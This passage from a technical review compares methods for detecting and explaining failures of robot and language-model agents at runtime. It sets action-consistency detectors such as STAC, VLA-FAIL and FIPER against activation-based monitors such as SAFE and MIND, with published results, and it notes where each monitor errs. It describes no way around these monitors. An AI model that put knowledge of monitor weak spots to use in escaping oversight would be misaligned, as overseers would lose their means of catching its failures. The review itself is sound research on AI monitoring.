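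The explainers also saw a simplified version of the agent's actions. The agent could change generation by −5, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 or 5 megawatts, but the prompt said only "decrease", "hold" or "increase". These labels were enough to identify a wrong action, which is defined by direction alone, though an explainer could not distinguish a cut of 1 megawatt from a cut of 5. Raval and colleagues think the labels probably affected how often the explainers failed, but they did not measure the effect. Rerunning the same cases with the exact megawatts in the prompt would measure it.

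## Comparisons with methods that read an agent's internals

In most of these studies, the people and models had access only to the agent's behaviour. An analyst with white-box access can also study the agent's *activations*, the numbers its network computes when turning an observation into an action. Robot arms are a good test of whether this helps, because a timely alarm can stop an arm before it breaks something.

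### The case for each

An agent affects the world only through its actions, so a method that examines actions measures the behavior that can cause harm. It works on any agent, even after engineers replace the network. It is also unaffected by internal differences that don't affect behavior, such as those among the 82 taxi networks that behaved identically.

Reading an agent's internals may help distinguish between different causes of the same action. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. An observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early, and these faults may need different repairs. Activations also exist before the arm moves, so they could give an earlier warning. Reading them takes little extra computation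 because the network already produces them, whereas estimating an action distribution can take many samples.

### Conflicting plans and unfamiliar scenes

Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then predict again, so consecutive predictions overlap. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) uses this overlap to detect failures, with a method called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). At each prediction, STAC samples many action sequences and measures how far their distribution is from that of the previous prediction over the steps they share. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, set so that 95% of known successful runs stay below it.

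STAC compares distributions because a good policy may have several ways to do a task. Suppose a policy passes a pillar on the left or the right with equal probability, and its next prediction gives the same probabilities. One sample from each prediction would disagree half the time, but the distance between the distributions is zero. If instead the probability of going left drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 2.5 bits.

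Agia and colleagues compared STAC with detectors based on *embeddings*, a network's numerical summaries of images. In one simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box of a different size from those in training. The policy succeeded in 41% of runs.

| Detector | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% | 93% | 14.7 s |
| Embeddings from the policy's own network | 100% | 0% | 1.6 s |
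| Variance of the sampled actions | 28% | 100% | 17.3 s |

The embedding detector was 13 seconds faster than STAC, but it raised an alarm in every run because the new boxes looked unfamiliar whether or not the policy could handle them. Embedding-based detection did well on another task, where unfamiliar scenes tended to be the ones the policy failed on.

In tests dominated by policies that failed while acting consistently, for example by stalling or drifting off course, STAC caught only 44% of failures. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot was making progress. STAC and the model together caught 93% of failures, but the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. The vision-language model GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer, so it was suited only to failures that do not need an immediate response.

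### A detector trained on hidden states

An embedding detector trained only on successful runs can recognise unfamiliar situations, but it can't learn which situations tend to lead to failure. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on both successful and failed runs of *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The detector, also called SAFE, is a small network that takes a VLA's last hidden layer as input and outputs a failure score. Gu and colleagues tested it on tasks that were not used in training.

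The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST are VLAs, and LIBERO and SimplerEnv are simulated benchmarks.

| Detector, on unseen tasks | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π₀-FAST, LIBERO | π₀, LIBERO | π₀, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
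| SAFE, version with memory | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| STAC, 10 samples | – | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| STAC, 1 sample | – | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Variance of gripper actions, 10 samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

An action-based detector came first in two of the four columns, but no single action-based detector did well in all four. STAC does not apply to OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time, so a fair average leaves that column out. Across the other three columns, the simpler version of SAFE averages 0.80 and single-sample STAC averages 0.74. Most of that gap comes from SimplerEnv, since the averages on the two remaining LIBERO columns are 0.77 and 0.75.

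The comparison favours SAFE in two ways. Gu and colleagues ran STAC with 10 samples instead of the original 256, which would be too slow for a large VLA. Unlike STAC and the variance measures, SAFE also learned from labelled failures. Training a small network on the action-based scores with the same labels would show how much of SAFE's advantage comes from the activations.

SAFE requires much less computation at run time, adding less than a millisecond per prediction, whereas drawing ten samples made π₀ 1.5 times slower and π₀-FAST 2.2 times slower. However, SAFE requires someone to collect failures beforehand. For a test on a physical robot, Gu and colleagues recorded 30 failed and 30 successful runs on each of 13 tasks.

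### Combining actions and activations

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for both failed runs and repeated sampling. Its action-based detector compares the overlapping parts of two plans and divides the mismatch by the distance the arm covers in that stretch. A 1 cm mismatch therefore scores 0.1 when the arm is travelling 10 cm, and 1 when it is making a precise 1 cm movement.

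The internal detector uses the *Mahalanobis distance* to measure how far the last-layer activations lie from those in the training data. This distance accounts for how much each activation normally varies and how activations vary together. For example, if a single activation has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 8 has a squared distance of 9. If the standard deviation were 3, the squared distance would be 1.

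The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well a detector catches failures without raising false alarms, on three tasks with a physical robot. A perfect detector scores 1. The expected score from random guessing depends on how often the policy fails, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task and policy | Conflicting plans | Unfamiliar activations | Alarm from either |
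|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Blocks, π₀.₅ | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Drawer, π₀.₅ | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Cups, π₀.₅ | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Conflicting plans were the better signal on Blocks, which requires precision, and unfamiliar activations were better on Drawer, a long task with several stages. Each policy ran only about 80 times per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The combination never came last, but on Blocks it did worse than the action-based detector alone because it also includes the internal detector's false alarms.

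Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use a stricter rule. Their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the policy's embeddings look unfamiliar and its sampled actions have high entropy. They reason that a policy can often handle a new scene, and that its actions can be briefly uncertain even in a successful run.

The analysis uses entropy because variance can be high even when the agent has a clear choice between distinct actions. Suppose half the sampled movements go 10 cm to the left and half go 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², but the entropy is only 1 bit. If the samples are instead spread evenly over the 20 cm between those points, the variance falls to about 33 cm², while the entropy, computed with 1 cm bins, rises to 4.3 bits.

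The choice of rule depends on whether missed failures or false alarms do more harm. Suppose two detectors make independent errors, and each catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. Raising an alarm when either detector responds catches 96% of failures, with false alarms in 9.75% of successful runs. Requiring both to respond catches 64%, with false alarms in 0.25%. Römer and colleagues nevertheless report that FIPER was more accurate and faster than earlier methods across five environments.

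### From an alarm to a named concept

These detectors reduce an agent's condition to one or two scores, which can show that something is wrong but not what. Ahmed and colleagues designed MIND to detect a problem and explain it from the same activations. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few items, called *features*, from a large dictionary. For OpenVLA, the dictionary has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at once.

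MIND then gives features names from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature fires, and Ahmed and colleagues check that the name still holds on new runs. At each step, the monitor records whether each named feature is active, how much it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on and off. The failure score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so its distance from the average score in successful runs divides exactly among them:

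s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here zⱼ is one of the recorded numbers, z̄ⱼ is its average in successful runs, and wⱼ is its weight. For example, if "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and its recent activity is 0.6 instead of the average 0.1, it adds 1.0 to the score. If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and an activity of 0 instead of 0.5, it adds 1.5. The missing grasp then accounts for 60% of the rise and the early closing for 40%. A language model turns the largest contributions into a short note.

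Ahmed and colleagues did not compare MIND with any action-based detector. Their main baseline was a monitor of the same design that read all the activations without naming them. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Policy | Tasks | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Three simulated sets | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA | Two simulated tasks | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.58, 0.72 |
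| π₀.₅ | Four simulated tasks together | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π₀.₅ | Two tasks on a physical robot | 0.74, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.60 |

The readable monitor, which uses named features, detected failures about as well as the one that uses the full activations. The experiment cannot show whether either would outperform a monitor that reads the robot's actions. On the physical robot, the results for both are also consistent with guessing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how little of each failure was recorded. The operator stopped a failing attempt soon after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with 64% to 66% for OpenVLA. The small number of attempts does not seem to be the main reason, because a monitor trained on equally few OpenVLA runs still reached a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00.

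The explanations were less successful than the alarms. The notes gave the right failure type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a mechanical rule applied to the same record was right for 16. Most of the language model's statements matched the record, so the record itself seems to be the main limit. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this limit to the list of concepts, which does not cover the phases that distinguish the failure types.

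The naming rule may also contribute. A feature can be named "bowl grasped" even if it fires in only 5% of the cases where the policy has grasped the bowl. When it fires, the name is probably right, but when it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that there was no grasp. Several features can share a name and together cover more of these cases. Still, the notes often rely on features not firing, as when they report that no grasp feature became active.

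### When an alarm comes early

Gu and colleagues marked by hand when each failed run went wrong, and found that SAFE could sometimes raise an alarm before that point. Such early warnings make internal methods attractive, but they may partly reflect how SAFE was trained. Its labels cover whole runs, so training pushes the score up at every step of a failed run, including steps before any mistake. SAFE may therefore respond partly to scenes in which the policy usually fails, which can be useful to an operator but does not locate an error.

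Ahmed and colleagues trained their monitor only on the part of each failed run after the failure had begun. On two of the three OpenVLA sets, the monitor that used all activations raised its alarms sooner than the best one that used named features. But 29% to 38% of its alarms on those two sets came before the failure, compared with 7% to 21% for the named features across all three sets. Ahmed and colleagues regard such alarms as reactions to early differences between runs, but some could be correct predictions. Rerunning the policy many times from the moment of the alarm, as Shen and colleagues did with a coding agent, would show whether success was already unlikely.

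Most of MIND's alarms came after the failure had started. With π₀.₅ in simulation, the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the monitor of all activations. On the physical robot, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures in one task, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The operator typically stopped it about two seconds after the attempt went wrong, so the alarm probably came around the time of the mistake.

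Action-based methods can also give early warning, because a predicted action sequence exists before the arm carries it out. In *VLA-FAIL*, the action-based score is slower than the internal score because it is smoothed. Plans change even in successful runs, so Seligmann and colleagues give each new value a weight of only 10%. If the mismatch jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score takes seven predictions to pass 0.5. The internal score needs no smoothing and can respond at once.

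### Testing an internal explanation by editing the agent

Explanations based on an agent's internals need the same kind of test as behavioural ones. In 2020, Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested claims that other researchers had based on saliency maps of Atari agents. They altered the game, for example by moving the bricks in Breakout, and checked whether the maps and the agent's actions changed as the claims implied. Often they did not, and the three concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

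The same year, Hilton and colleagues studied an agent trained on CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues later found goal misgeneralisation. They identified features in its network that responded to objects such as obstacles and enemies, and used them to trace some of the agent's failures. To test whether the network used these features as they thought, they edited the weights to make the agent blind to particular hazards and checked whether it failed at those hazards more often.

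Ahmed and colleagues tested MIND's features in a similar way, by holding one feature at a high value while the robot moved. With OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movement concepts. The share of steps in the concept's direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while changing other features to the same degree had little effect.

In the same test on π₀.₅, holding the feature named "move in the +x direction" at a high value reduced movement in that direction from 36% of steps to 6%. The feature did fire when the policy was about to move that way, but strengthening it pushed the arm the other way, so an engineer who relied on the name to correct the robot's movement would have made it worse. Directions that Ahmed and colleagues found with labelled examples had the same problem, so the autoencoder did not cause it.

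### Stable behaviour and correct behaviour

In the bandit experiments, agents that committed prematurely stopped testing their options. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of commitment inside a language-model agent. They had Llama-3.1-70B attempt 100 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, ten times each using a search tool. They then measured how similar the model's hidden states at the fourth step were across the ten attempts at each question.

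Higher similarity was correlated with less variation in the number of steps (r = −0.35) and with more uniform action sequences. The first correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions. Mehta and Datta found the same relationship with two other models and on a second benchmark. With Llama on HotpotQA, it appeared only on the easy questions (r = −0.57 versus −0.02 on the hard ones).

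A simpler measurement, the similarity of the retrieved text across attempts, predicted the variation in steps better than hidden-state similarity did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for the retrieved text, hidden-state similarity added no detectable predictive power. An analyst can compare the retrieved text from the log, without access to the model's internals.

The hidden states also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.903 on the 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly, and 0.932 on the 21 where it was usually wrong but mostly gave the same answer. The difference could easily be chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if similarity indicated correctness. Classifiers trained to predict whether a single attempt was correct did no better than guessing. Mehta and Datta explain that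 the agent was nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given question, which left little difference between attempts for a classifier to learn.

They also tried to change the agent's commitment directly. At the third step, they added either an instruction to commit to a strategy or neutral text of the same length.

| Text added | Hidden-state similarity | Variation in number of steps | Correct answers |
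|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The neutral text made the hidden states more similar without making the behaviour more uniform. The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral text, but there was no evidence that it improved accuracy. Mehta and Datta conclude that similarity could help decide which questions should get more attempts or a human review, but that a separate check is needed to tell whether the answer is right.

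Internal access therefore does not solve the problem posed by policies A and C, which depend on their state to the same degree and differ only in whether their actions are good. An analyst who understood every weight in policy C could explain why it chooses R in state X, but would still need the designer's reward to call that choice a mistake. SAFE can separate failed runs from successful ones because people or simulators had already labelled its training runs, and the activations help to apply those judgements to new runs.

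### Using gradients to explain a behaviour

Rachum and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. The analyst defines a behaviour from action probabilities, using any function m that takes a policy and returns a single number, and then uses the network's gradients to find what produces that behaviour. For the warehouse robot, m could be the probability of waiting beneath an ordered shelf when another robot is alongside, minus the probability when no other robot is alongside. The logged decisions give m ≈ 55/60 − 0/40 ≈ 0.92.

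If the observations are fixed in advance, an analyst can calculate how a small change to any weight would change m. The same kind of calculation shows how each training record changed the weights. Multiplying the two gradients gives the record's influence on the behaviour:

Iᵢ = ∇m(π) · ∇L(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is a training record and L is the objective that training maximizes. Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient of m is (2, −1), and a record's gradient is (1, 0.5). The influence is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so a training step of size 0.01 on this record raises m by about 0.015.

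This could help explain why the robot waits, which the warehouse counts did not show. If the most influential records were those in which it moved near another robot and received a collision penalty, that would support the idea that the penalty is too high. But the method covers only the current round of training and misses any effect a record had on what the agent experienced later. Its formula also assumes a simpler weight update than most PPO implementations use.

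Rachum and colleagues outline two other ways to explain m. The first would give each input, such as the distance to the neighbouring robot or its speed, a share of m by hiding the inputs in every combination. With 20 inputs, that means more than a million combinations. The second would search for the smallest change to the policy that lowers m to a chosen level, then show in which states the action probabilities had to change.

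Rachum and colleagues did not implement any of the three methods. Their only result comes from a simulated car on a highway, where they picked six observations in which the agent's action led to a crash two steps later. They tracked m, the average probability of those actions, during training. The agent first learned to avoid crashes, then began to drive faster and crashed more often. They attribute this change to the rewards. Driving at full speed earned up to 0.4 more per step than driving slowly, and the penalty for a crash was 1, so three fast steps were enough to offset it (leaving aside any later rewards that the crash prevented). This explanation did not need gradients, so the proposal's main claim remains untested.

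### The approaches compared

| Approach | Access needed | Cost | What it localises | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action counts from logs | Black-box | Low, apart from labelling text | Kinds of state in which the agent acts differently from a reference | Mistakes an effect of task difficulty for a cause of failure |
| Consistency of overlapping plans | Predicted actions, including those not carried out | One to several hundred samples per prediction | The moment when plans begin to conflict | Misses confident, consistent mistakes |
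| Reruns and changed actions | Black-box, with an environment that can be reset | Up to hundreds of reruns per failure | The step at which the chance of success falls | Cannot place small drops precisely |
| Distance from familiar activations | White-box, with training data or successful runs | About one extra pass through the network | The moment when the situation becomes unfamiliar | Raises alarms in new scenes that the agent can handle |
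| Classifier trained on activations | White-box, with labelled successes and failures | Under a millisecond per prediction, after collecting failures | The moment when a run begins to resemble earlier failures | May respond to a hard scene instead of a mistake |
| Named internal features | White-box, with labels for each concept | Training on up to millions of activation vectors | Concepts whose activity is unusual | Names the wrong type of failure |
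| Gradients of a behaviour measure | White-box, with training records | One gradient per training record | Training records that strengthened a behaviour | Misses effects on later rounds of training; untested for this purpose |
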